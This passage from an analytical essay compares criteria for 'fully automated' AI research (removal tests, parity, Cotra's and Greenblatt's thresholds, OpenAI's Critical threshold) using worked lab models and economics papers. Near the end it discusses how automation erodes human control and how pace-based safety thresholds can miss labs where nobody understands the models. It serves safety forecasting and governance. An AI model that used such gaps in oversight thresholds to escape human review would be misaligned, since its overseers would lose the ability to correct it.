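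Basu describes how removing workers could even raise output. In his model, wages are so low that workers are undernourished. When some of them leave, wages rise, and those who remain eat better and get more done. Researchers are not short of food, but a lab might have so many of them reviewing the same plans that a smaller group would move faster. Here is an invented example, with the AIs and compute held fixed:

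| Researchers | Progress per month |
|---|---|
| 300 | 95 |
| 50 | 110 |
| 0 | 100 |

With 300 researchers, this lab has reached supremacy, because dismissing all of them would raise its progress from 95 to 100. But keeping 50 would raise it further. The researchers hold the lab back only because there are too many of them or they are badly organised.

Basu compares two ways of counting surplus workers, which give different results in this case. The usual measure is the largest number who could leave without output falling below its original level, which makes all 300 researchers surplus. Basu prefers to count how many would have to leave for output to reach its maximum, which gives 250. His measure stays consistent if researchers leave in stages. After 250 have left, the usual measure no longer counts any of the remaining 50 as surplus, because losing them would reduce output by 10 units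 a month. Anyone claiming that people can no longer contribute to AI research should therefore compare the lab without researchers to the lab at its most productive staffing level, not just to the lab as currently staffed.

### A lab with too few chips

A lab's researchers can have too little compute for their experiments, just as Lewis's extra workers had too little land. A lab with no AI agents might have 300 researchers who can each prepare two experiments a month, but only enough chips to run 400 experiments a month in total. Up to 100 researchers could leave, and the rest could still prepare enough experiments to keep every chip busy. Each researcher's marginal product is therefore zero even though the lab uses no AI, so a marginal product of zero doesn't prove that research is fully automated.

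In practice, the extra researchers would probably add a little, because a lab that can choose the best 400 of 600 proposals should learn more than one that runs whatever 400 it has. This depends on research taste, since the extra proposals help only if the lab can recognise the good ones.

The shortage of experiment compute limits the AIs as well. In the AI Futures Model, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less as a project runs short of compute.

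To find out why a researcher adds nothing, we can ask what would happen if the lab had more chips. If the researcher would become useful, the cause was a shortage of chips. If AI agents could use all the new chips to run experiments just as good as the researcher's, they have taken over that person's job. We can also ask what would happen if all the researchers were removed. A lab without agents would stop completely, whereas a lab whose agents had replaced its researchers would carry on.

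A marginal product of zero may also be temporary. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects that labs with vast amounts of AI labour could move towards research that needs less compute per unit of labour. Extra human researchers might then become useful again, if they were still good at something the agents were not.

### Whether the instrument could have detected a contribution

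A lab may find no measurable contribution from its researchers because of how it measures progress. Recent correspondence chess is an extreme example. The 33rd world championship final began in 2022 and ended in August 2025. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 of its games were draws, and the only ten wins occurred because one player died. Ten players shared the title. According to Tani's 2026 report of the same name, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws.

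Some of these players may have analysed their games much better than others, but we can't tell from the scores. We also can't conclude from the scores that the humans added nothing, because no engine entered by itself for comparison. If good engines can already hold a draw in almost every position, a human could improve many moves without changing any result. Similarly, a benchmark on which every new model scores 99% would not measure how much the people who built the models contributed.

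Whether humans appear to add anything can depend on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams in 2005–2008 with a similar number by programs alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched the judge's choice, but they fell slightly short of the programs on the average size of their errors.

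In an older version of the study, Regan used an engine called Rybka 3 as the judge. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the results, so he repeated the work with Stockfish 4. A lab that uses its own AIs to grade research plans should worry about the same bias, because the AIs may prefer plans that resemble their own and undervalue what people add.

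Measures of a whole lab's progress are also imprecise. A measure as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic could easily fail to show that 300 people were adding 3%.

As with the removal test, a single year may be too short to capture rare ideas. Suppose the agents make steady progress, and once every five years the researchers have an idea that moves the lab forward by an extra year. Over five years the lab makes six years' worth of progress, a sixth of it due to the researchers. Yet in four of those years, even a perfect measurement would show that they had added nothing.

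A useful claim of zero contribution has to name the measure, the period and the smallest contribution that the measurement could have detected. Someone could check, for example, whether the researchers add less than 2% on a given index over twelve months. A claim that they "add nothing measurable" is easier to satisfy the worse the measurement is. A lab that can't detect contributions smaller than 15% would pass the zero-contribution test even if its 300 researchers still produced a tenth of its progress.

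## When the two tests disagree: a worked model of a lab

A small model of a lab can show how far apart the removal test and the zero-contribution test can be. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs at a real lab. For each unit of progress, the lab has to get through a fixed list of work, one piece after another. Before AI, the researchers need a month to finish the list, so the lab makes 1 unit of progress a month. Three numbers then describe the AIs:

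- f is the share of the work that AIs do, measured by how long it used to take people.
- s is how many times faster than people the AIs do that share.
- q is how fast the AIs would do the rest, relative to the researchers, if they had to. At q = 0.25 they take four times as long to reach an equally good result.

The time needed for one unit of progress is then:

- with the researchers: f/s + (1 − f)
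- without the researchers: f/s + (1 − f)/q

Suppose AIs do 90% of a lab's work ten times as fast as people did, and would be a quarter as fast as the researchers at the remaining 10%, which might consist of choosing directions and spotting misleading results. A unit of work is what people alone did in a month. With the researchers, the AIs' part of a unit takes 0.09 months and the humans' part takes 0.1, for a total of 0.19 months per unit, or 5.26 units a month. If the researchers leave, the AIs' original part still takes 0.09 months but the rest takes 0.4, so the rate drops to 2.04 units a month, a removal loss of 61%.

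This lab clearly fails a removal test that tolerates a 25% slowdown. Yet its AIs alone would make twice as much progress as the lab did when it had only humans. A board that compared the company with its own past might think it safe to dismiss everyone, but a rival with the same AIs and a full staff would then move more than twice as fast as the company.

The lab has also passed parity, because losing the AIs would cut its progress by 81%. The example fits Cotra's expectation, on Planned Obsolescence, that humans will still be better than AIs at many important subtasks when AI research first reaches parity, so losing the humans would hurt a lot.

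The researchers fail the zero-contribution test by a wide margin, since they account for 3.22 of the 5.26 units. Before AI, they contributed 1 unit, which was everything the lab produced. So their contribution has more than tripled while the removal loss has fallen from 100% to 61%.

### What "99% automated" leaves open

The AIs in the example do 90% of the work, but the researchers' 10% takes up more than half of the lab's time. That share of time, together with q, determines the removal loss. Making the AIs faster at their part increases the loss, because the lab then spends a larger fraction of its time on the researchers' part.

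If s is very large, the AIs' part takes almost no time, so a unit of progress takes about 1 − f with the researchers and about (1 − f)/q without them. The ratio of these times doesn't depend on f, so the removal loss tends to 1 − q. With q = 0.25, this limit is 75%, whether the AIs do half of the work or 99% of it.

At lower speeds the share does matter. If AIs do 99% of the work at ten times human speed, the removal loss is only 22%, so the lab passes with a 25% tolerance. If those AIs then become a hundred times faster, but their judgement on the last 1% doesn't improve, the lab speeds up from 9.2 units a month to 91, and the AIs alone would speed up from 7.2 to 24. The lab now fails, even though both speeds have risen, because the removal loss is 73%.

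If AI does 99% of a company's research, it also matters how much of the lab's time the last 1% takes and how well AIs would do it.

### Researchers can become more valuable until the end

Suppose the lab adds 1% more human labour, so the humans' part of the work goes 1% faster. Before AI, this would have raised progress from 1 to 1.01 units a month. In the lab where AIs do 90% of the work, it raises progress from 5.263 to 5.291, a gain 2.76 times as large. For a very small addition, the ratio of the two gains is (1 − f) / (f/s + 1 − f)², or 0.1/0.0361, which is 2.77, so the marginal product of human labour has nearly tripled.

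The table follows the same lab as AIs take over more, with s = 10 and q = 0.25 throughout.

| Share of work AIs do | Progress with researchers | Progress without | Removal loss | Marginal product of human labour (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 0.49 | 73% | 1.65 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 1.14 | 68% | 2.55 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 2.04 | 61% | 2.77 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 3.39 | 51% | 2.38 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 7.19 | 22% | 0.84 |
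| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% | 0 |

Human researchers' marginal product peaks when AIs do about 89% of the work and stays above its old level until they do nearly 99%. With AIs a hundred times as fast as people, the peak comes at about 99% and is 25 times the old level. A lab that relied on a gradual decline in its researchers' usefulness to warn it of full automation could therefore get no warning until automation was almost complete.

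In the 99% row, the lab passes the removal test with a 25% tolerance, but its researchers still add 1.98 units a month, about twice what the whole lab produced before AI.

Keeping q fixed is a simplification. AIs will probably start by taking over the jobs they do best, so the last few per cent may be work they do at much less than a quarter of human speed. But AIs that can do more of the list are probably getting better at the rest of it too.

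Models of the whole economy can produce a similar rise and fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation at first benefits workers almost exclusively. Total wages then peak and fall, although output keeps growing. When machines are plentiful and hard to substitute for people, the change can come quickly once automation crosses a threshold.

### Why the last human task can matter so much

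*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives another reason why automating most of a job can make the worker more valuable. In its model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of all the tasks in the job, so one bad task can ruin the result, just as the failure of a rubber O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others.

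*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the arithmetic in general terms, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher has ten hours for ten tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. If the researcher spends an hour on each task, every quality is 1 and so is output. Now suppose a machine takes over nine tasks and does each at quality 0.8. The researcher spends all ten hours on the tenth task, raising its quality to 10. Output rises to 0.8⁹ × 10, or about 1.34, even though the machine does each of its nine tasks worse than the researcher did.

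Suppose instead that the machine does every task at quality 1, as well as the researcher used to. With the researcher on the tenth task, output is 10. If the researcher leaves and the machine does all ten, output is 1. The machine alone matches the old human-only process, yet the removal loss is 90%. This example exaggerates the effect, because ten hours of thought rarely make a decision ten times better, and an AI could spend more computing time on the last task. But it shows why an AI that matches people's old performance on every task may still be a poor replacement for people who now concentrate on one.

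The same thing can happen in the lab model. So far, its researchers have done the remaining 10% at their old speed, and those who used to do the other 90% have been idle. If the idle researchers could all move to the remaining 10% and help finish it ten times as fast, progress would rise from 5.26 to 10 units a month. The AIs alone would still make 2.04, so the removal loss would rise from 61% to 80%.

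Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, a worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to employing that worker also improves. In a lab, each researcher could add more progress every year while the AIs come closer to managing without them. Salaries might respond to either change, so they would be hard to interpret.

The end may also come abruptly because of how firms decide what to automate. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm keeps paying the salary after automating this one. If this is the last task, automating it can save the whole salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to invest. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms automate in discrete steps, sometimes several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly. A lab might therefore go from depending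 on its researchers to dismissing them in few visible steps.

### How strong bottlenecks are in research

The lab model is a version of Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole program when part of it runs faster. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a more general model in which progress depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. With one setting of the third factor, the general model matches Amdahl's law.

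With that setting, Jones considers a field that spends a third of its research budget on machines and the rest on people. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. If infinitely good AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people do, progress would speed up by a factor of 4. If it took over 90% of them, the factor would be 225.

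In the lab model, infinitely fast AIs that do 90% of the work make the lab only ten times faster. Part of the difference comes from the machines that Jones's field already has. More importantly, his lab spends the money it saves through automation on the tasks that people still do. This is another reason to treat the first numbers in this section as conservative estimates of how much people and AIs could do together. But it is doubtful that ten times the money would make the remaining work ten times faster, since researchers can duplicate one another's efforts.

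Jones cites some evidence that bottlenecks are common. In estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, the median field is close to Amdahl's law. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to AIs. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

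A bottleneck can also make people easier to remove. Jones notes that research needs equipment that AI doesn't replace, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. For an AI lab, the equivalent is the chips that run experiments. Suppose every unit of progress in the lab model also takes a month of waiting for experiments, which neither people nor AIs can shorten. A unit then takes 1.19 months with the researchers and 1.49 without them. The removal loss falls from 61% to 20%, so the lab passes the test with a 25% tolerance. The AIs are still just as bad at the researchers' work, but that work now takes up a much smaller part of the lab's time.

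### 1,500 researchers and enough compute for 1,000

The tests disagree in the opposite direction for a lab with 1,500 researchers, no AI agents and only enough experiment compute for 1,000 people. As in the earlier example of a lab short of chips, the last researcher's marginal product is zero. The lab could lose 500 people without slowing progress, but research would stop if all 1,500 left.

If we interpret the zero-contribution test as a claim about marginal product, this lab passes it, even though its removal loss is 100%.

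How closely a real lab could resemble this one depends on whether extra labour can make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models and gets opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and research compute are strong substitutes, so the 1,500th researcher could still help, perhaps by designing experiments that need less compute. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and it finds that labour and compute are such strong complements that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to establish which model is right.

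The contrast between losing some researchers and losing all of them can be even sharper in a lab full of AIs. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, if a lab has more people than it needs for the tasks only humans can do, the rest work alongside the AIs, and the lab's research capacity is the sum of its human and AI labour.

Suppose the lab has 100 researchers and AIs that can do the work of another 9,900, for a total capacity of 10,000 researchers, and only 0.5% of tasks are human-only. If half of the researchers leave, capacity falls by 0.5%. If 99 of them leave, capacity is still about 91% of the original, based on the paper's formula and its estimate of how well one task can make up for another. If the last one leaves, capacity falls to zero because nobody can do the human-only tasks.

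The example shows that a lab can't safely use the effect of removing nearly everyone to estimate the effect of removing everyone. Dismissing 99 of its 100 researchers would slow this lab by less than 10%, but it would still fail the removal test. In a real lab of that size, one person probably couldn't do all the human-only work.

### Researchers who add something but would not be missed

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. In the future he describes, people still work and are still useful, but they matter less and less.

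Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. He concludes that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Once that happens, the contributions of people and compute add together instead of multiplying, and a person's work is worth the compute it saves.

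Suppose that in the imagined lab of 300 researchers and 50,000 agents, the agents can do everything the researchers do, but it takes ten agents to replace one researcher. The researchers then do as much work as 3,000 agents, so the lab has the equivalent of 53,000 agents. Removing the researchers would reduce its research labour by just under 6%. If the lab grows to 5 million agents with the same number of researchers, their share falls to 0.06%.

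Such a lab would pass any reasonable removal test, though the researchers' contribution would never be zero. Keeping them on the payroll could even make sense if each cost less than ten agents. In practice the lab would also pass the zero-contribution test, because no existing measure of a lab's progress could detect a difference of 0.06%.

Restrepo argues that reserving an essential job for people works badly once compute has grown enough, even though the economic principle of comparative advantage might seem to support it. That principle holds that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. In a lab, the researchers might similarly do all the choosing between plans while the agents did everything else. But if the number of agents rises a hundredfold and the same 300 people judge all their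 plans, judging holds up the rest of the work. The lab does better to have agents judge plans too, even if each judgement uses a lot of compute.

Restrepo extends the argument to science, where scientists' labour and research compute add up in the same way, and in the long run the growth of compute determines how fast technology improves. He illustrates his title by imagining that half of us stopped working. Today the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes "we would not be missed". This resembles the removal test, except that only half of the people are removed.

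His model also suggests that researchers would lose their importance more suddenly if AI ability limits automation than if compute does. If AI ability is the limit, a skill keeps a scarcity premium until AIs can do its last remaining task, and its wage then drops at once to the value of the compute it saves. If compute is the limit, AIs take over each task only when there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. In a lab short of chips, researchers' importance might therefore decline more gradually than the last rows of the table suggest.

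Restrepo's result assumes that compute keeps growing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if compute has a permanent ceiling, people may keep an essential physical job forever, because replacing them would take more compute than there is. Every lab's compute is also limited in any single year, so a lab might be far from the long-run outcome Restrepo describes when someone has to decide whether its research is fully automated.

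Restrepo's other assumption, that no task stays human-only, matters even more for the removal test. In both his model and the one with 100 researchers, human and AI labour can add up, and each person's share can be tiny. But removing everyone barely affects Restrepo's lab, while it stops the other lab completely because only humans can do 0.5% of the tasks there.

### Which test implies which

The table assumes that both tests use the same measure of progress, the same period and the same compute, and remove the same people. "Removal test" means the version that tolerates a 25% slowdown.

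| If this is true of a lab | Is this also true? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total human contribution is zero, or the lab has reached supremacy | It passes the removal test | Yes |
| It passes the removal test | Total human contribution is zero | Not necessarily: people may still add up to a quarter of its progress |
| One researcher's marginal product is zero | Total human contribution is zero | Only if further departures would make no difference either; false for the lab with 1,500 researchers |
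| Total human contribution is zero | One researcher's marginal product is zero | Yes, if adding researchers never slows the lab down |
| It passes the removal test | It has reached adequacy | Yes |
| It passes the removal test | It has reached parity | Yes, if the humans alone would make at most 75% of its current progress |
| It has reached parity | It passes the removal test | Not necessarily: the first worked example has a removal loss of 61% |
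| AIs do 99% of the work | It passes the removal test | Only if the last 1% takes little of the lab's time or AIs would do it nearly as well as people |
| AIs can do every task, and human and AI labour add up | It passes the removal test | Yes, once the AIs' labour is worth more than three times the humans' |
| AIs can do every task, and human and AI labour add up | Total human contribution is zero | No, but it may become too small to measure |

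## Choosing a tolerated slowdown between the two tests

If its researchers left, a lab whose AIs can barely do research alone would lose nearly all its progress, while a lab that passes the zero-contribution test would lose none. Anyone who defines full automation by removal has to pick a tolerated slowdown between these extremes. Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt have each described a version of parity, which usually falls towards the more lenient end of that range, and a stricter limit, which is 25% for Cotra and about 5% for Greenblatt.

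### Two versions of parity

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines parity as the point at which losing the AIs would hurt a lab more than losing the humans. She sets no percentage for it. Her definition compares two imaginary labs, one with only humans and one with only AIs, and the real lab reaches parity when the AI-only lab would be faster.

Greenblatt borrows the term in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) (SWE means software engineering), but he changes the comparison. A company reaches his version once it is "better off firing all humans working in that domain" than going back to the AI of 2020. This comparison is easier to picture because AI labs existed in 2020 and people remember roughly how they worked. It also lets the lab keep its older, simpler tools, so nobody has to decide whether those count as AIs. The AI of 2020 could do very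 little research, so a lab should reach both versions at nearly the same time.

Neither version covers AI that is used in the research process but doesn't do a researcher's job, such as the models labs use to write training examples and grade other models' answers. If the lab loses these models too, giving up its AIs slows research much more, and the lab reaches parity sooner. If a removal test takes away human graders, it should, to be consistent, count AI graders as AI labour.

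Greenblatt also removes more people than Cotra does. Cotra removes the leading company's technical staff, while Greenblatt removes everyone there who can program or has done machine learning research, which would include a programmer in the billing department.

### What each percentage asks of the AIs

Greenblatt uses "full automation" more strictly than Cotra does, to mean the point at which "firing all humans would only slow things down by ~5%". He gives this figure in a footnote without explaining it. He thinks a lab is only slightly less likely to reach this point by the end of 2028 than to reach parity.

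The lab model from the previous section shows how far apart these criteria can be. AIs in that lab do 90% of the work ten times as fast as people did, and the lab makes 5.26 units of progress a month, compared with 1 unit before it had AI. The remaining number, q, is how fast the AIs would do the other 10% of the work, relative to the researchers. To keep the removal loss down to L, they need:

q = 0.1 / (0.19 / (1 − L) − 0.09)

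| Criterion | Removal loss allowed | Progress the AIs must make alone | q needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Anything below 100% | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Parity | 81% | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Cotra's full automation | 25% | 3.95 | 0.61 |
| Greenblatt's full automation | 5% | 5.00 | 0.91 |
| Zero total contribution | 0% | 5.26 | 1 |

At parity, the AIs in this lab are nine times slower than the researchers at the work that people still do, and dismissing everyone would cut the lab's progress by four-fifths. To meet Cotra's threshold, the AIs must be more than five times as fast at this work as they are at parity. To meet Greenblatt's 5% threshold, they need to be only about 50% faster than that.

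Cotra writes that by 25% she meant AIs "somewhat better than parity". That description suits a lab that AI has not sped up very much. If AI has made a lab X times as fast as it would be without any, parity allows a removal loss of up to 1 − 1/X. That limit would be 47% if X were 1.9, the acceleration that METR estimated for Anthropic. If X were 1.33, it would be 25%, and parity would coincide with the 25% criterion. The two criteria are far apart at the example lab, but the lab might go from meeting parity to meeting the 25% criterion quickly, since Cotra expects AI research to go from parity to supremacy within about a year.

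### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is a parity criterion for coding, which is only one part of research. The forecast's main text describes an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, which sounds as if the project would lose nothing by dismissing its coders.

As with the Superhuman AI Researcher, a footnote sets a lower bar, requiring AIs in a present-day lab to be "as productive on their own as only human coders with no AIs". Present-day coders do have AIs, and if these make them 50% more productive, a lab that replaced them with an Automated Coder that only just qualified would lose a third of its coding output.

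The footnote also specifies two things that both versions of parity leave open. Its 5% limit on compute rules out an AI that needs half the lab's chips to write code and leaves too few for experiments. It also sets the comparison with a present-day lab, which in this forecast means late 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as labs get faster. An earlier milestone from the same forecasters, the superhuman coder, had a stricter efficiency requirement.

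A reader of Greenblatt's post expected AI research parity to come before an Automated Coder, and asked why he thought the Automated Coder more likely in every year of his forecast. The example lab shows how an Automated Coder can come first. Suppose the 90% of the work that AIs do is all coding, and the other 10% is choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The AIs code ten times as fast as people did, so they qualify as an Automated Coder if they stay within 5% of the compute. But if q is 0.05, the lab is well short of parity, because the AIs are so slow at the other 10% that they alone would make only 0.48 units of progress a month, less than half of what the lab made before it had AI.

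### The choice of baseline

A "25% slowdown" is ambiguous unless we specify the baseline pace. Cotra uses the lab's pace at the time, including all the help it gets from AI. Someone who remembers how the lab used to work might instead compare the AIs' pace with the pace the lab would have without AI. The table gives the q that the example lab needs for each baseline.

| Tolerated slowdown | Compared with the lab's current pace | Compared with the lab without AI |
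|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| None | 1 | 0.11 |

With a 25% tolerance, the AIs have to be more than seven times better at the researchers' work under Cotra's baseline than under the other one. The choice of baseline matters much more here than the choice between 25% and 5%.

The bottom right figure is the same as the one for parity, because parity is a removal test that allows no slowdown relative to the lab without AI. Parity looks like a loose criterion only because the lab without AI is so slow.

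The baselines move further apart as AIs get faster at the work they already do. If the example lab's AIs did their 90% a hundred times as fast as people, instead of ten times, parity would require a q of 0.10 and Cotra's threshold would require 0.73. Faster coding would therefore move the lab slightly closer to parity but further from full automation in Cotra's sense, even with no change in the AIs' judgement.

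A definition can compare the lab with a fully staffed version of itself in the same months, as the detailed removal test earlier does. A lab can measure its own pace in a past year, but that is a less reliable baseline. A lab with ten times as many chips as it had in 2024 may beat its 2024 pace even with mediocre AIs, or fall short of it with excellent ones because the easy improvements are gone.

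### How arbitrary 25% is

Cotra calls her threshold arbitrary and invites readers to choose a bigger or smaller number. The lab model also gives no reason to single out 25%, because the required q rises smoothly as the tolerated slowdown shrinks, from 0.55 at 30% to 0.61 at 25% and 0.68 at 20%. By contrast, adequacy, parity and supremacy each mark a real change in how much a lab depends on its people.

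A more serious problem is that the same percentage can require very different AIs at different labs. Suppose every unit of progress also takes three months of waiting for experiments, instead of the one month in the previous section's example. A unit then takes 3.19 months with researchers and AIs together, and 4 months with researchers alone. This table compares the q needed in that lab with those in the two earlier versions.

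| Criterion | Example lab | AIs 100 times as fast at their share | Three months' wait per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25% slowdown | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 5% slowdown | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The wait doesn't affect parity, because it would delay both a human-only lab and an AI-only lab. It makes the two percentages much easier to meet, and 25% becomes looser than parity. A forecaster who lists the criteria in order of strictness is therefore assuming that AI has made the lab at least a third faster.

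This makes a percentage a poor way to compare AIs across companies. The same AIs could pass the 25% test at a company with few chips and fail it at a company with many. But a company would still want to know the percentage before dismissing anyone, because it measures how much progress the company would lose.

### Reasons for a loose or a strict threshold

A loose threshold gives earlier warning. A company or government that plans to act when research becomes fully automated will want to do so before people have become unnecessary. Cotra thinks that by parity the world would effectively have millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. If so, the biggest change would come while human researchers were still contributing a great deal.

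A loose threshold is also easier to check. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic had a confidence interval that extended down to 1.5, which is 21% lower. A measurement with that much uncertainty might barely detect a 25% loss, but it could not distinguish a 5% loss from none.

However, a quarter of a very fast lab's progress is a lot. If the example lab's removal loss were exactly 25%, its researchers would be adding 1.32 units a month, more than the whole lab produced before it had AI. Many people would hesitate to call that full automation. At 5%, the researchers would add 0.26 units a month.

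Companies would also treat the two losses differently. After a 25% slowdown, a company would make nine months' progress in a year, so a rival with the same AIs and a full staff would gain three months on it every year. After a 5% slowdown, the rival would gain less than three weeks, and the company might make up the difference by spending the saved salaries on chips. Greenblatt's threshold is therefore a better guide to when a company might choose to lay off its researchers.

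The choice of tolerated slowdown also matters for human control. A company that would lose a quarter of its speed without its researchers has a strong commercial reason to keep them informed and let them make decisions. If it would lose only 5%, that reason is almost gone, and people stay involved mainly because the law or the company's own caution requires it. Someone worried about losing human control might start preparing at the loose threshold (25%) and treat the strict one (5%) as the deadline.

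However, a strict threshold can be hard to meet if a small amount of human time greatly improves the AIs' work. Greenblatt gave AIs two very large software projects, with guidance that had taken him an hour or two to write. The AIs appeared to complete between three and twelve months of useful work on them. He still expected large gains from having a person give the AIs 15 minutes of tips every day or so, because they often lost sight of the bigger picture and made mistakes that someone with little knowledge of the project would notice. A lab with AIs like these might use very few hours of human work and still lose far more than 5% of its progress if that work stopped.

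### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks also use thresholds, which commit the company to act when a model crosses them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security.

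The upper threshold, Critical, is OpenAI's definition of fully automated AI R&D. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- It causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks.

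At that point OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards and security controls. Neither threshold depends on what would happen if people left. The High threshold measures how much AI helps researchers who stay. The pace condition measures how fast people and AIs progress together, and the remaining condition compares an AI with a human scientist.

These thresholds may change. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But in September OpenAI was still assessing Astra against essentially the 2025 wording of that threshold, so the self-improvement thresholds probably still applied.

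OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, has separate tiers for the risk of losing control of a model. The top tier covers a model that is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects" and can work by itself for long periods. This tier also compares the model with experts. A lab with such a model might still depend on people for the remaining complex projects.

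The article *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical threshold as too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how long "several months" is. According to the article, outside evaluators had examined every tracked category in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 except self-improvement.

The article adds that Anthropic used a twofold speedup as its threshold, while OpenAI uses a fivefold one. In the lab model, if AIs do their share of the work ten times as fast as people would, the pace of progress doubles once that share reaches 56% and quintuples once it reaches 89%. A twofold threshold would therefore give a much earlier warning.

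OpenAI's warning comes later still because the pace must last "several months". If that means 12 weeks, a lab producing a new model generation every four weeks would have produced three by the time it met the condition. By OpenAI's example, the same progress would have taken 60 weeks in 2024.

The article instead proposes that companies halt when an independent body judges that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This measure, developed by METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. A single number from an outside evaluator would be better than an undefined "generation", but a two-month horizon may be too long to measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately.

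The result would also depend heavily on which tasks METR chose. In March 2026, Greenblatt thought that public models already had a time horizon of a month to several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. On METR's own tasks, he thought the horizon was about twenty times shorter. The same models might therefore have passed the proposed threshold on one set of tasks and been well below it on the other.

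### Passing on pace and failing on removal

The example lab with q at 0.25 makes progress 5.26 times as fast as it did without AI. If its pace without AI equals its 2024 pace, and it sustains the faster pace for several months, it meets OpenAI's pace condition for fully automated research. But removing its researchers would cut its progress by 61%, so it fails both Cotra's and Greenblatt's thresholds.

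A lab could meet the pace condition even if q were zero. Its AIs could then do none of the researchers' part, and research would stop the day people left. A lab can therefore reach OpenAI's Critical threshold before it reaches adequacy.

Greenblatt's account of AI research makes the fast lab fairly plausible. As he understands it, much of today's progress comes from relatively uninteresting research, so very fast AI engineers would speed a lab up a lot even without especially good taste. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgement, while the AIs ran large parts of each project on their own. He also thinks that AIs' taste and judgement are improving much more slowly than their general agentic ability. If that continues, labs could work at the faster pace for some time before their human researchers become removable.

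The opposite case is a lab whose AIs do all the research one and a half times as fast as people did in 2024, and whose remaining human researchers can't improve on the AIs' work. The lab would lose nothing by dismissing those researchers, but it is far too slow to meet the pace condition. Its AIs also might not count as superhuman scientists if each is only as good as a competent researcher.

| | Fast lab, q = 0.25 | Fast lab, q = 0 | Slow lab without human input |
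|---|---|---|---|
| Progress compared with no AI | 5.26 times | 5.26 times | 1.5 times |
| Removal loss | 61% | 100% | 0% |
| Parity | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cotra's 25% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greenblatt's 5% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| OpenAI's fivefold pace | Pass | Pass | Fail |

OpenAI set its Critical threshold because rapid acceleration could produce new capabilities and risks faster than the company's oversight can handle them. Measuring pace makes sense for that danger, and both fast labs would rightly meet the threshold. The slow lab poses a different danger, because its models could go through several generations without anyone there needing to understand how they work. People would have more time to notice, but a rule based only on pace would never require them to look.

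The difference also affects how to interpret companies' statements about themselves. In September 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quoted OpenAI as saying that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, "is not happening today". That statement would remain true of a lab that had passed OpenAI's fivefold threshold but still relied on people to choose its experiments.

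## What evidence could show that a criterion has been met

To run the detailed removal test, a lab would have to send its researchers home for a year and a half. If the AIs were poor researchers, the lab would fall far behind its rivals in that time. No lab is likely to take that risk just to find out whether the criterion has been met.

The evidence therefore has to come from smaller experiments and records of ordinary work. A few of these come close to a removal test, but most only show how much of the work AIs do.

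### Handing over a whole research area

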